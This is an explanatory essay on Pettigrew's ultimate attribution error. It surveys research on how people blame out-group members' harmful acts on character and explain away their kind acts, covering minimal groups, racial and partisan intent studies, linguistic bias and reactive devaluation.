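# Intergroup hostile attribution and the ultimate attribution error

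## How people explain behaviour, and what Pettigrew proposed in 1979

The ultimate attribution error is a bias in how people explain the actions of members of other groups. People who show it blame an outsider's harmful act on bad character, but explain an outsider's kind act as the result of luck, pressure or calculation. Thomas Pettigrew, an American social psychologist, named the pattern in 1979. His proposal belongs to the study of attribution, which is how people explain why someone acted as they did.

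When a stranger drives through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian, the pedestrian may decide that the driver is careless or enjoys soaking people. These are dispositional, or internal, explanations, which attribute behaviour to the actor's character, ability or intent. Or the pedestrian may suppose that the driver never saw the puddle, or that an oncoming lorry left no room to steer round it. These are situational, or external, explanations, which attribute behaviour to luck, pressure, accident or other circumstances. A pedestrian who blames the driver is more likely to shout or remember the number plate than one who blames the lorry.

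If the car carries a rival football club's flag, the driver belongs to an out-group, meaning any group that the perceiver sees as "them". The perceiver's own group is the in-group. Pettigrew's idea concerns how this group membership affects the way the perceiver explains the driver's behaviour.

### A bias that applies to everyone

Well before Pettigrew wrote, psychologists had found that people generally lean towards dispositional explanations. In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) explain how people ought to reason by comparing actors to balloons. A balloon that rises on a still day probably holds helium, but one that rises on a windy day may have been carried up by the wind. Harold Kelley, an attribution theorist, stated this rule in 1967 as the discounting principle, under which an observer should be slow to attribute an act to a trait when the situation offers another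 plausible cause.

People often infer someone's attitudes from behaviour that the situation explains. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some students that the essayist had chosen which side to argue, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Jones and Harris expected students to see that an assigned essay is not evidence of its author's opinions. Yet students still inferred that the author of an assigned pro-Castro essay somewhat favoured Castro, though the inference was much weaker than when the author had chosen freely. Later experimenters repeated the result many times and ruled out the more obvious explanations, such as students misunderstanding the instructions.

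Lee Ross, a psychologist at Stanford, gave the tendency its best-known name, the fundamental attribution error, in a 1977 paper. He meant that people underestimate how much situations shape behaviour and overestimate the role of personality. In a Stanford account of his work, Ross traces his interest to the "tremendous difference between being the questioner and being the answerer". Whoever picks the questions can look clever by asking about things they happen to know. Gilbert and Malone prefer the term correspondence bias, and argue that it covers several different mistakes with separate causes. In the simplest case, the observer is unaware of the situation, as the pedestrian on the pavement may never have noticed the lorry. In others, the observer knows about the situation but misjudges its force, or settles on a trait first and then corrects too little for the circumstances.

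Ross's fundamental attribution error applies to all actors. It predicts that a pedestrian splashed by a car will blame the driver's character whether or not the driver is an outsider, and that a driver who stops to offer a lift will get credit for a generous nature, even if a passenger talked them into it. In Pettigrew's group version, the explanation depends on who acted and on whether the act was good or bad. Both errors lead people to blame character for an outsider's harmful act, so a study that shows only this cannot tell them apart. The predictions differ when an outsider offers a lift. The pedestrian would be too quick to call that driver kind under Ross's error and too slow under Pettigrew's.

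### Pettigrew's proposal

Pettigrew presented his idea as an extension of Gordon Allport's work, whose 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice* had established the framework for research on the subject. In *Intergroup prejudice*, Pettigrew (2008) restates Allport's definition of prejudice as negative opinions about an out-group without sufficient evidence. In his 1979 paper, Pettigrew asked how someone with such opinions would explain what out-group members do, and he made two claims.

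Pettigrew's first claim is that when prejudiced people see what they regard as a negative act by an out-group member, they will attribute it to that person's disposition more than other people would, and more than they would if a member of their own group had done the same thing. Often they will treat the bad disposition as inborn. His second claim is that when prejudiced people see what they regard as a positive act by an out-group member, they will tend to discount it by treating it as an exception or attributing it to luck or special advantage, unusual effort, or the situation.

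The table applies this to the driver in the rain.

| | Driver from the in-group | Driver from the out-group |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful act:** soaks a pedestrian | Situational: the road was narrow and the puddle hard to see | Dispositional: the driver is careless or spiteful, as "they" are |
| **Kind act:** stops to offer a lift | Dispositional: the driver is a generous person | Explained away: the driver wanted something, felt obliged, or is unlike the rest of "them" |

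Pettigrew's two claims are about the right-hand column, with in-group acts as the standard of comparison. Reversing the comparison gives the left-hand column, and later researchers have tested both. The explanation in the bottom right cell need not be strictly situational. A perceiver can admit that a driver has a good character but keep a low opinion of the group by treating the driver as "unlike the rest of them".

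The words "what they regard as" also matter, because the perceiver decides whether an act is good or bad. One pedestrian may see a stranger's offer of a lift as kind, while another finds it alarming and so has no kind act to explain away.

Pettigrew predicted that the bias would be stronger when perceivers were aware of their own group membership and the actor's, and when they had a personal stake in the act. He also expected it to be stronger between groups with a history of intense conflict and especially negative stereotypes of each other, and where ethnic divisions coincided with national and economic ones. On this account, a flag on a car should have little effect on the pedestrian's explanation in a friendly league, but a large effect if it is a recent enemy's flag in a divided city.

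Pettigrew also limited the proposal to prejudiced perceivers, which short summaries tend to omit. This limit makes the claim harder to test than it appears from the table. An experimenter who compares how two groups explain each other's acts without measuring their prejudice is testing a broader claim than Pettigrew's. If the comparison shows no bias, he could answer that the sample contained too few prejudiced people. If it shows bias throughout the sample, the pattern extends further than he proposed. Later tests only partly supported his proposal.

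Intergroup hostile attribution means reading hostile intent into an act because the actor belongs to an out-group, and even a person who is mild with everyone else can do it. It differs from the hostile attribution bias studied in research on aggression, which is the tendency of some people, especially aggressive ones, to see hostile intent in ambiguous acts no matter who commits them. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Kenneth Dodge, aggressive boys reacted to another boy's ambiguous damage to their puzzle as if he had meant it, while other boys gave him the benefit of the doubt.

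### Groups with no history

The conditions Pettigrew listed make the bias hard to study. Groups with a history of conflict also have real grievances, so a harsh explanation of an enemy's act may rest on experience as much as on prejudice. To find out what group membership does by itself, researchers need groups without a past. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, had already devised a way to create them, called the minimal group method. A minimal group is based only on an arbitrary label, and its members have no shared history, contact or common interest.

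Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Tajfel's team asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots a screen showed, or to say whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group he belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or "the Klee group". The group was supposedly based on his answers, but the experimenters had assigned it at random. Participants did not know who else was in which group. Each participant then divided money between two other people and could not award any to himself. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, stress that he knew only the recipients' code numbers and groups, such as member 51 of the X group and member 33 of the Y group.

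The boys had to choose between payment options that served different aims. Suppose the options range from 19 points for a teammate and 25 for an outsider to 7 for the teammate and 1 for the outsider. The first option is better for both recipients, while the last gives the teammate 12 fewer points but puts him ahead. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) found that the boys were influenced most by the wish to maximise their own group's lead, even when this meant giving up other advantages. Getting the most money for the in-group also mattered, but getting the largest total for everyone had no significant effect. According to Tajfel and Turner, fairness mattered too, so the typical participant favoured his group without taking all he could for it. In a 1973 follow-up, Billig and Tajfel told participants that the groups had been decided by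 chance, and the favouritism persisted.

Early critics objected that the participants might have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. A schoolboy given only a group label may conclude that he is supposed to use it. Tajfel and Turner replied that in reports after the sessions only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that these few did not always act on it. Tajfel added that even if a hint from the experimenter was enough, someone would still have to explain why it produced rivalry so easily, when the boys could as well have shared fairly or teamed up to take as much as possible from the experimenters. This is a good reply, but it partly concedes the objection, because it allows that people may know a script for group rivalry and follow it when prompted. It also leaves open how often they follow it unprompted.

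A recent critique, *Manufacturing Pessimism*, similarly argues that the method removes everything people normally use to decide who gets what, such as need, merit and past favours, and so makes bias look clearer and more persistent than it is outside the laboratory. This is an objection to using the experiments to measure everyday discrimination, but a much weaker one to using them to isolate the effect of a label, which is what research on attribution needs them for.

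Two other limits are more relevant to Pettigrew's idea. Tajfel's participants handed out money and were never asked to explain anyone's behaviour, so the 1971 results show favouritism but don't test attribution. Favouring one's own group also falls short of hostility to the other. Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, argue that an intuitive mistrust of outsiders is enough to produce in-group favouritism, and that open hostility develops when groups also have opposed interests and feel threatened. Minimal groups have neither opposed interests nor a sense of threat, so finding biased explanations between them would suggest that the bias needs very little to arise, while finding none would be weak evidence about groups at war.

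Most of the early participants came from Western countries, many of them university students, and researchers have only recently tested the method more widely. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, studied 1,850 people. They sorted participants into groups by a colour-identification task, then offered them choices between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player would gain much more. The odds of the generous choice were about 4.6 times as high when the other player was a teammate. At those odds, a person who was generous to an outsider one time in five would be generous to a teammate slightly more than half the time. Favouritism appeared in every country, but its size varied considerably. It was larger where government was less effective and, contrary to the researchers' registered prediction, in more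 individualist societies. The groups were not quite minimal, because each participant first competed against a member of the other group for a cash bonus. The researchers included this contest to make the groups matter more, and it may explain some of the favouritism.

A larger study, *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases* (Yang, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), should settle more. The team registered its questions before collecting data and plans to recruit more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, who discuss the 20-country results from August 2025, describe the study as still to come. According to Colombia's Pontificia Universidad Javeriana, which lists the study among its projects, the team expects favouritism towards minimal groups in every society, with more of it where people move easily between groups and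 trust strangers. The study also compares bias towards a minimal group with bias towards a cousin and towards a fellow national, to see whether people who strongly favour one kind of in-group also favour the others. The reverse is possible, since people with tight family ties might feel little loyalty to a group that an experimenter made up a few minutes earlier. In that case, minimal groups would be a poor guide to how real groups behave.

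## How a harmful act by an out-group is read as intended

Explaining a harmful act, unlike sharing out money in Tajfel's experiments, takes several judgements, though people often make them so quickly that they feel like one. The communication textbook *A First Look* illustrates three of them with a driver who stops at a red light and throws an empty drink can into the gutter. The person in the car behind thinks "I saw that!", then "You meant to do that!", then "You're a slob!" If the driver belongs to an out-group, the observer may then think that everyone in that group is a slob.

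For a shove between two men, the steps run as follows:

1. The observer labels the act, as a violent push or as horseplay.
2. The observer decides whether the man meant harm.
3. The observer infers a trait from the intent, such as an aggressive nature.
4. The observer extends the trait to the man's group.

Group membership can bias any of these judgements, and a bias in an early one affects those that follow. Someone who mistakes horseplay for an attack can reason correctly from there and still think badly of a man who was only joking. So it matters which judgements an experiment measured, and the best-known experiments measured only one or two.

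### Labelling the act

*Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence* (Duncan, 1976) is the classic test of labelling. White undergraduates watched a videotape of two men in a heated argument, believing it was a live conversation in another room. They classified the men's behaviour using a modified version of a standard scheme for coding behaviour in discussions. The argument ended with one man giving the other an ambiguous shove. Duncan varied the race of both men, so some students saw a Black man shove a White man, some saw the reverse, and others saw two men of the same race.

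According to Brown's textbook *Prejudice* (1995), more than 90% of the students called the shove "violent" or "aggressive" when the man who shoved was Black, and fewer than 40% did when he was White. Unsigned student notes on the paper, posted on the study site Knowt, give 75% and 17% for "violent" alone. The notes are a weak source, but their figures are compatible with Brown's, which also count the milder label "aggressive". Most of the students who saw a White man shove a Black man thought the two were "horsing around", according to *Social Relations*, a chapter of a Macmillan psychology textbook.

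Duncan also asked the students why the man had shoved the other person. They preferred situational explanations when he was White and dispositional ones when he was Black. This looks like Pettigrew's first claim, but the difference in explanations could come entirely from the students labelling the shove differently. A student who had just classified it as violent would need to explain why the man turned violent, and his temper is an obvious candidate, while a student who saw it as fooling about would have little to blame on his character.

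Duncan's experiment is also old and narrow. The observers were all White students, they judged a single scene, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Interpreting Aggression*, a student study by Nabors, shows the risk of relying on one pair of videos. About 300 online participants watched a waiter spill water on a customer, who accused him of doing it on purpose. They blamed the White waiter more than the Black one, the opposite of what Nabors had predicted. Nabors attributed this partly to bad acting, because the White waiter's spill looked deliberate. Duncan's tapes could have had the same problem, since different men had to play the parts. There is no sign that the Black actors shoved harder, but a gap as large as Duncan's, found with one short scene, needs to be confirmed with a second.

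### A stereotype that both groups know

Sagar and Schofield (1980), in *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions*, avoided the acting problem by using drawings. They showed 40 Black and 40 White sixth-grade boys, aged about 11 or 12, drawings of ambiguous encounters, each with a spoken or written account. In one, a boy bumps into another in a hallway, and in another, a boy borrows a classmate's pencil without asking. The researchers changed the characters' race only by shading the drawings, as Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) explain in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, so the bump was the same in every version.

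Sagar and Schofield found that both Black and White boys rated the behaviour as meaner and more threatening when the boy responsible was Black. Duncan's study could not have shown this because all its observers were White. If the boys had been siding with their own group, each group would have judged the other's characters more harshly. Instead, both groups were harsher on Black characters, as would be expected if they had all picked up the idea that Black people are aggressive. Sagar and Schofield concluded that the boys were applying a widely known stereotype to a particular person, and that their ratings did not reflect hostile attitudes of their own.

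The result is hard to explain by intergroup hostile attribution, because a Black boy who finds a Black character meaner is judging a member of his own group. For the White boys, the stereotype and the group boundary predicted the same ratings, so their ratings alone could not show which was responsible. The difference between stereotype and group boundary also matters for groups without a reputation, such as Tajfel's "Klee group", because observers have no stereotype of aggression to apply to them.

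Later work supports the explanation that the bias comes from a shared stereotype. Correll and colleagues built a video game in which men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet, and players had to "shoot" only the armed men. Under a tight time limit, players shot about 16% of the unarmed Black men and 12% of the unarmed White men. They failed to shoot about 12% of the armed White men but only 7% of the armed Black men. The size of this bias varied with how players perceived the cultural stereotype, but not with their personal prejudice, and Black and White players in a community sample showed it equally. The game used 20 models, 10 of each race, so one man's acting could not explain the result. Telling a phone from a gun is a very basic kind of labelling, and players had hardly any time to think about motive. In *Not actually angry*, Parenting Science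 reports similar research in which Black adults were as likely as White adults to see anger in Black pupils who weren't angry.

Personal prejudice may still matter in a subtler way. Correll and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which Patricia Devine flashed words connected with Black Americans and stereotypes about them, but none directly about violence, too briefly for participants to notice. People who had been shown more of these words rated a stranger's ambiguous behaviour as more hostile, though Devine never mentioned the stranger's race. In 1997, Lepore and Brown used only words for the group itself, not the stereotype, and found the effect only among more prejudiced participants. Perhaps most people know the stereotype, but it comes to mind unprompted mainly in people who are already hostile. That would give some support to Pettigrew's decision to limit his claim to prejudiced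 perceivers.

The finding with children may not hold everywhere. For a master's thesis, *Children's Perceptions of Ambiguous Interracial Interactions*, Wefferling (2020) showed 41 children aged 9 to 13 cartoon clips of similar encounters. Most of the predictions failed, although the children rated Black characters as stronger, as Sagar and Schofield's boys had. A sample this small could easily have missed a modest effect. American children in 2020 may also have judged these scenes differently from boys forty years earlier.

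### Inferring intent

Sagar and Schofield's ratings of how mean a boy's behaviour was suggest, but do not directly measure, whether people thought he meant it. Researchers on political partisanship have asked about intent directly. They start from the side-effect effect, which Liao, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions*, define as the tendency to judge whether an act was intentional by whether its outcome was good or bad. Suppose a factory owner adopts a new process to save money, knowing that it will pollute a river. People tend to say he polluted the river intentionally. If the process cleans the river instead, they are less inclined to say he cleaned it intentionally, though he cared just as little about the river in both cases.

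A legislator can support a rule that cuts pollution while regretting that it may cost jobs. Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues (2022), in *The partisan trade-off bias*, asked Democrats and Republicans about policy side effects that were unintended but unavoidable. Across five studies with 1,236 participants, people in both parties thought that the other party's politicians wanted and intended the bad side effects of their policies. They did not think so when their own party proposed policies with the same types of side effects. The bias appeared for taxes, environmental regulation, gun control and voting rights.

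Democrats and Republicans each suspect the other party of malice, whereas Sagar and Schofield's boys did not mirror each other in this way. The two parties therefore cannot both be applying one shared stereotype about which of them is malicious. Each is biased against its out-group, so this is a much better example of intergroup hostile attribution than the shove in Duncan's study.

In their own experiments, Liao and colleagues found that people's judgements of intent depended on how much they cared about the thing affected. One rival explanation is therefore that Democrats care more about some harms and Republicans about others, and each side sees intent where it cares most. But this can't easily explain why the same people excused the same kind of harm when their own party caused it. Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues instead attribute the bias to distrust. In one of their experiments, they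 altered how much participants trusted the other side and the bias shrank, which is better evidence than a correlation between distrust and suspicion would be.

This result is limited as evidence of error, because opponents may sometimes welcome harm that they describe as regrettable, so a suspicious partisan is not always wrong. Whether such suspicion can be a reasonable inference is a separate question. The wider habit of favouring one's own party is well established. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, on whether people judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it suits their politics. However, those experiments did not examine judgements of intent.

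A more recent paper, *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* (Staples and Plaks, 2024), gives a messier picture. It used stories about killings to separate two things people usually mean by intent, which are having the aim in mind while acting and controlling the movement that causes the result. In the first study, with 397 participants, a man called Alex wants to drown his former girlfriend. In one version he carries out the plan. In another he is thinking about killing her when she trips, hits her head and falls into the lake. In a third he is absorbed in untangling a rope, and his tug on it sends her into the water. In the last he is thinking about the rope when she trips. Participants saw a photo of Alex as either a Black or a White man, and rated how intentional his actions were and how much he deserved blame.

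Overall, Alex's race made no significant difference. Participants judged him more harshly as a Black man only when he had the killing in mind and the woman died by accident. Staples and Plaks infer that observers give a White man the benefit of the doubt when intent is ambiguous and withhold it from a Black man. The evidence for this is thin. Only one of their four comparisons was significant, and its p-value of .013 just misses the usual threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. When Alex pulled the rope without thinking about the killing, the difference ran the other way but was not significant. Accounting for participants' scores on three scales, which measured prejudice or the wish to avoid it, did not change the pattern. The data date from 2014.

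The second study, with 1,054 people in 2022, replaced race with politics. A man kills his uncle for an inheritance, and his social media posts show that he is a liberal or a conservative. Participants generally judged him more harshly when they disagreed with his politics, and this effect was much larger than any effect in the race study. Liberals were harsher on the conservative when he controlled the movement without having the killing in mind, and even when he neither controlled the movement nor had the killing in mind. These were not the conditions in which Staples and Plaks had expected the bias from the first study. Among the more conservative participants, the bias against the liberal was weaker and only marginally significant. Staples and Plaks point out that the sample leaned left, so their "conservatives" were closer to centrists. Their ratings also combine intent with blame, so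 some participants may have wanted to punish an opponent without thinking that he had meant it any more than an ally would have.

Even so, ambiguity seems to matter, and not only in stories about murder. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, White participants saw less harm than Black participants in an ambiguous case of cultural appropriation involving literature, but the two groups saw similar harm in a blatant case, a culture-themed party. People have more scope to excuse or condemn an act as they wish when it allows an innocent reading.

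### From intent to character

A person can believe that someone meant harm on one occasion without deciding that he is a harmful person. Duncan's students mostly explained the Black man's shove by something about him. Sagar and Schofield's boys rated a Black character's behaviour as meaner, but their ratings of his personal characteristics generally followed what he had done as an individual. The exception was strength, which they attributed to Black characters whether they gave or received the bump. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why their results differ, but together they suggest that a biased label for an act does not automatically lead to a biased view of the person's character.

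Stereotypes of a group also affect which acts people blame on character. Brown describes an experiment by Macrae and Shepherd (1989) in which people explained an assault and an embezzlement, supposedly committed by either a labourer or an accountant. They blamed the offender's character more when the crime fitted the stereotype, as when the accountant had embezzled. General hostility towards accountants would not explain this result, because it would have made people blame the accountant's character for the assault as well.

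The words used to describe an act may help make it seem like a trait. Anne Maass and colleagues (1989) asked residents of rival quarters of an Italian city to describe cartoons of people from both quarters in the weeks before an annual horse race between them. Residents described bad behaviour by a rival in more abstract words that implied a lasting disposition, and the same behaviour by a neighbour in concrete words tied to the occasion. The difference is roughly that between "he is violent" and "he pushed someone". Brown reports a similar pattern in newspaper coverage of an anti-Semitic demonstration at a basketball match between an Italian and an Israeli team, where Jewish newspapers described the demonstrators in more abstract terms than other papers did. Maass's team warned that such wording makes a bad reputation hard to lose. A general claim such as "he is violent" is hard to refute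 because a few instances of peaceful behaviour do little to disprove it.

### From one person to the group

Duncan's students and Sagar and Schofield's boys judged individuals, so their answers cannot show whether one man's act changed anyone's opinion of his group. Blaming a group can also mean two things. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, distinguish blaming everyone in a group for what a few members did from blaming a group for beliefs or conduct that seem widespread in it. Only the first kind of blame extends one person's trait to others. Someone who holds all liberals responsible for one murder is doing this, while someone who thinks most conservatives dehumanise migrants is making a claim about many people, which may be true or false.

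Alam and Gill argue, without reporting a new experiment, that people blame others more for the beliefs and intentions they infer behind an act than for the act itself. A man who interrupts a woman seems to think that women don't deserve respect. A listener who learns that he is deaf in one ear and hadn't noticed she was talking blames him less, though he still interrupted her. Partisans seldom get this kind of correction because they rarely watch their opponents do anything. They know them mainly from posts, polls and online videos, so they tend to blame their opponents for views they assume those opponents hold.

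People who see a harmful act by an out-group as intended may start with a view of the group rather than with the act. They infer from that view what the group's members want, then interpret whatever a member does in that light. They may also provoke the behaviour they expect. Brown describes a two-part experiment by Word and colleagues, published in 1974, in which White participants interviewed Black and White applicants whom the researchers had trained to act alike. The interviewers sat further from the Black applicants, stumbled over their words more, and ended the interviews about a quarter sooner. The researchers then trained interviewers to treat White applicants the way the first interviewers had treated either the White or the Black applicants. Independent judges, who watched only the applicants, rated those treated like the Black applicants as less calm and less suitable for the job.

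## How a kind act by an out-group is explained away

A hostile observer expects harmful acts from an out-group, so a kind act is harder for him to explain. If he attributes it to the actor's character, as he does with harm, he has to admit that one member of the group is a good person, and that others might be too. He can revise his opinion of the group or look for another explanation of the act. Pettigrew's second claim was that prejudiced people tend to keep their opinion, and he described four explanations that allow them to.

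### A returned wallet, explained four ways

Suppose a woman drops a wallet containing £200 on her way out of a football match, and a man in the rival club's scarf runs after her and hands it back. She has always thought of that club's supporters as dishonest. Pettigrew classified the explanations available to her by whether the cause lies inside or outside the man, and by how far anyone can control it. People can control how hard they try, for instance, but not their luck or temperament.

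| | Internal cause | External cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Low control** | Exceptional individual: "He's honest, but he's not like the rest of them." | Luck or special advantage: "He's obviously rich. £200 is nothing to him." |
| **High control** | Unusual effort: "He was trying very hard to do the right thing." | Situation: "Two policemen were watching, and he wanted a reward." |

An observer who thinks an out-group member returned a wallet because he is rich won't conclude that he is honest, and will expect a poorer member of the group to keep the money. Luck and special advantage explain achievements more naturally than kind acts. An observer who looks down on an out-group can say that one of its students got a good mark because the right questions came up, or won a university place because of a quota. Pettigrew's scheme resembles one that the American psychologist Bernard Weiner developed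 in the early 1970s, in which people explain success and failure by ability, effort, luck and the difficulty of the task.

Attributing a kind act to the situation can leave a person thinking worse of the out-group than before. If a woman decides that a rival supporter returned her wallet because two policemen were watching, she may conclude that rival supporters are honest only under supervision. Hope of a reward is an imperfect example of a situational explanation, since the reward comes from outside the man but the wish for it is his own.

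If the woman explains the returned wallet as the result of effort, she gives the man credit for the act but not for being honest, because an honest person doesn't have to struggle to give back a wallet. She may admire him for it and still expect him to give in to temptation next time.

### Treating the person as an exception

Of the ways to explain away a kind act by an out-group member, only treating the person as an exception gives them full credit for a good character. *Ultimate attribution error*, an encyclopaedia entry on Pettigrew's idea, describes this explanation as separating the person from the group. A woman who explains a rival supporter's kindness this way keeps her opinion of rival supporters because she no longer counts him as evidence about them.

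This explanation is also the easiest to keep when the kind act is repeated. If the same man returns her wallet twice more, she will find it harder each time to put it down to luck or a passing policeman, and will more readily believe that he is a remarkable person. If three different supporters each return it once, she has to make three exceptions, and her rule about supporters starts to look doubtful.

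Psychologists call this process subtyping, because the perceiver puts the exceptions in a separate subcategory and leaves the stereotype of the main group unchanged. In 1983 Renée Weber and Jennifer Crocker, whose results Brown reproduces, tested how the pattern of evidence affects it. They described members of occupational groups, such as corporate lawyers, some of whose behaviour contradicted the stereotype. One version spread the contradictory behaviour across many members, and another concentrated the same amount in a few. People's stereotypes changed more when it was spread out, because a few lawyers who broke the stereotype in every way were easy to treat as exceptions. Most people have no strong hostility towards corporate lawyers, so subtyping probably doesn't require prejudice, although prejudice gives people a stronger reason to do it.

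A good impression may not help even the person who makes it. Brown opens his book with a scene from a BBC documentary filmed with hidden cameras in Bristol in the mid-1980s. Geoff Small, a young Black man, looked round a flat to let, and the landlord told him that other people were coming to see it. Ten minutes later the landlord told a White visitor, Tim Marshall, that the earlier caller was a "nice enough chap" but "might create problems", and confirmed that Small would not get the flat. The landlord, who admitted to being "a bit of a racist", had noticed Small's pleasant manner but did not treat him as an exception to what he expected of Black tenants.

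### How the wording passes the explanation on

The woman will probably tell her friends about the wallet, and her choice of words will affect how they interpret it. Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler's linguistic category model (1988) orders the words people use about each other from concrete to abstract (Rubini and colleagues, 2007, *Increasing group entitativity*). The table follows that order.

| Type of word | Returned wallet | Stolen wallet |
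|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | "He handed her the wallet." | "He took her wallet." |
| Interpretive action verb | "He helped her." | "He robbed her." |
| State verb | "He respects people." | "He despises people." |
| Adjective | "He is honest." | "He is dishonest." |

In the Italian horse-race study, people described a rival's bad behaviour in abstract words, as a lasting trait. Maass's team found the reverse for good behaviour, which people described as a trait in someone from their own group and as a single event in a rival. They called this pattern the linguistic intergroup bias. In *Language use in intergroup contexts* (1989), they report that it appeared both when participants chose from prepared descriptions and when they wrote their own. Wenneker and Wigboldus, in *A Model of Biased Language Use*, give the example of an in-group member who "is intelligent" and an out-group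 member who "gave the right answer to the question".

Observers can also withhold credit through their choice of verbs, which is subtler than the ways Pettigrew listed. Arcuri and Maass (1993), in *Linguistic Intergroup Bias and Implicit Attributions*, gave participants accounts of successful and unsuccessful interactions and asked them to choose between two explanations of each. One explanation used an interpretive action verb, which implies that the actor caused the event but that it may not happen again. The other used a state verb, which implies that the actor was less responsible for the event but that it will last. Participants tended to choose action verbs for the out-group's good behaviour, even though these verbs give the actor more responsibility for it. An observer can therefore accept that an outsider did something kind, without attributing it to luck or pressure, and still describe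 it in a way that doesn't imply the outsider will be kind again.

Listeners then hear the explanation along with the news. Fiedler, Bluemke and colleagues (2003), in *On the different uses of linguistic abstractness*, point out that people learn many stereotypes from others, with little direct contact with the group. A friend who is told "they're thieves" instead of "he gave me back my wallet" gets a conclusion with no facts to check it against. Schoel and Roessel (2014), in *Communication of stereotypes*, compare two sentences about a pupil with a Turkish name, "Cem does not know the answer to the maths question" and "Cem is not well-educated". The first allows that Cem may know the next answer. They argue that such choices of wording are often more automatic than open discrimination, and harder to control or resist.

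People can talk about an out-group this way without disliking it. Maass and colleagues (1995), in *Linguistic intergroup bias*, asked 151 northern and southern Italians to describe good and bad behaviour by people from both regions. The participants used more abstract words for behaviour that fitted the regional stereotype, whether it was good or bad. Northerners, for example, expected southerners to be warm and hospitable, and described that warmth as a trait. In another experiment, with 192 participants, the researchers created the expectations themselves and found the same pattern. People can therefore fully recognise an out-group's kindness when their stereotype already includes it, but that kindness then gives them no reason to revise the stereotype.

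Hostility still seems to add to the bias. Maass and two colleagues studied the bias again in a later paper, also titled *Linguistic intergroup bias*, with hunters and environmentalists in one experiment (160 people) and northern and southern Italians in another (212 people). Participants showed a larger bias when the researchers had threatened their group's identity before asking for descriptions. Expectation alone would not explain this, unless the threat also changed what people expected.

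A speaker can also use abstract words in an outsider's favour. Fiedler and colleagues asked 75 students at two western German universities to write about East Germans to a fictitious Swede, who had told them that he either liked or disliked East Germans. The students used more abstract words for typical East German behaviour, as the work on expectations would predict, but also when they told him something that contradicted his opinion. People seem to make more general claims when they want to convince a sceptic. The woman might tell a friend who hates the rival club that the man was "honest", but would say only "he gave it back" to someone who needed no persuading.

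### Offers from an adversary

The £200 in the wallet is worth the same whoever returns it, but a peace plan or a pay offer is harder to value, and people often judge it partly by who made it. Reactive devaluation is valuing an offer less because an adversary made it. Lee Ross, who named the fundamental attribution error, studied it with Constance Stillinger and other colleagues in the 1980s, and *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes the experiments.

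In one study, researchers asked American passers-by about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. When told that President Reagan had proposed it, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. That share was 80% when the researchers credited the plan to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they credited it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Compared with crediting the analysts, naming Reagan raised the share by 10 points and naming Gorbachev lowered it by 36, so most of the gap came from suspicion of the other side and little from loyalty to the president.

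The campus experiment concerned Stanford's investments in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid, which many students wanted the university to sell. The researchers described two compromises. Under one, the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military. Under the other, it would sell everything if apartheid had not ended within two years. Students saw each plan as a smaller concession when they heard that the university was about to adopt it. Among those who heard that it was about to adopt the two-year deadline, 85% thought the immediate partial sale was the bigger concession, compared with 40% of those who heard that it was about to adopt the partial sale and 69% of those who heard of no decision.

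These results could have different causes. The students may have wanted whatever they were not getting, a common reaction that has little to do with groups. That cannot explain the arms experiment, where everyone judged the same plan and only the name attached to it changed.

In one study in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews read a real peace plan that the Israeli side had written. They rated it lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. According to *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, published by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), Ross later said in an APS lecture that Israelis preferred a Palestinian plan with an Israeli label to an Israeli plan with a Palestinian one. The label therefore affected their preference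 more than the difference between the two sides' actual terms did.

In another of their studies, Maoz and colleagues found that Israeli Arabs and Israeli Jews both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the "other side". When a proposal was attributed to the Israeli government, which was dovish at the time, Arabs and Jewish "hawks" thought it was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. This suggests that political camps can matter as much as national ones when people judge an offer.

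A further study examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. Readers might take "security arrangements" to mean a few border posts if they think a friend wrote the phrase, but a permanent army presence if they think an enemy did. The two groups of readers would then, in effect, be judging different plans.

Ross's own explanation was that people suspect the other side is offering a deal because it knows something they don't. If so, a more innocent reason for the offer should make it more attractive. Ross described an experiment in which one party listened to the other's argument and then handed over the proposal it had brought. In a second version, the party claimed to have changed its proposal after hearing the argument, although the terms were identical. The two sides were much more likely to agree in the second version. The claim may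 have flattered the other side as well as eased its suspicions.

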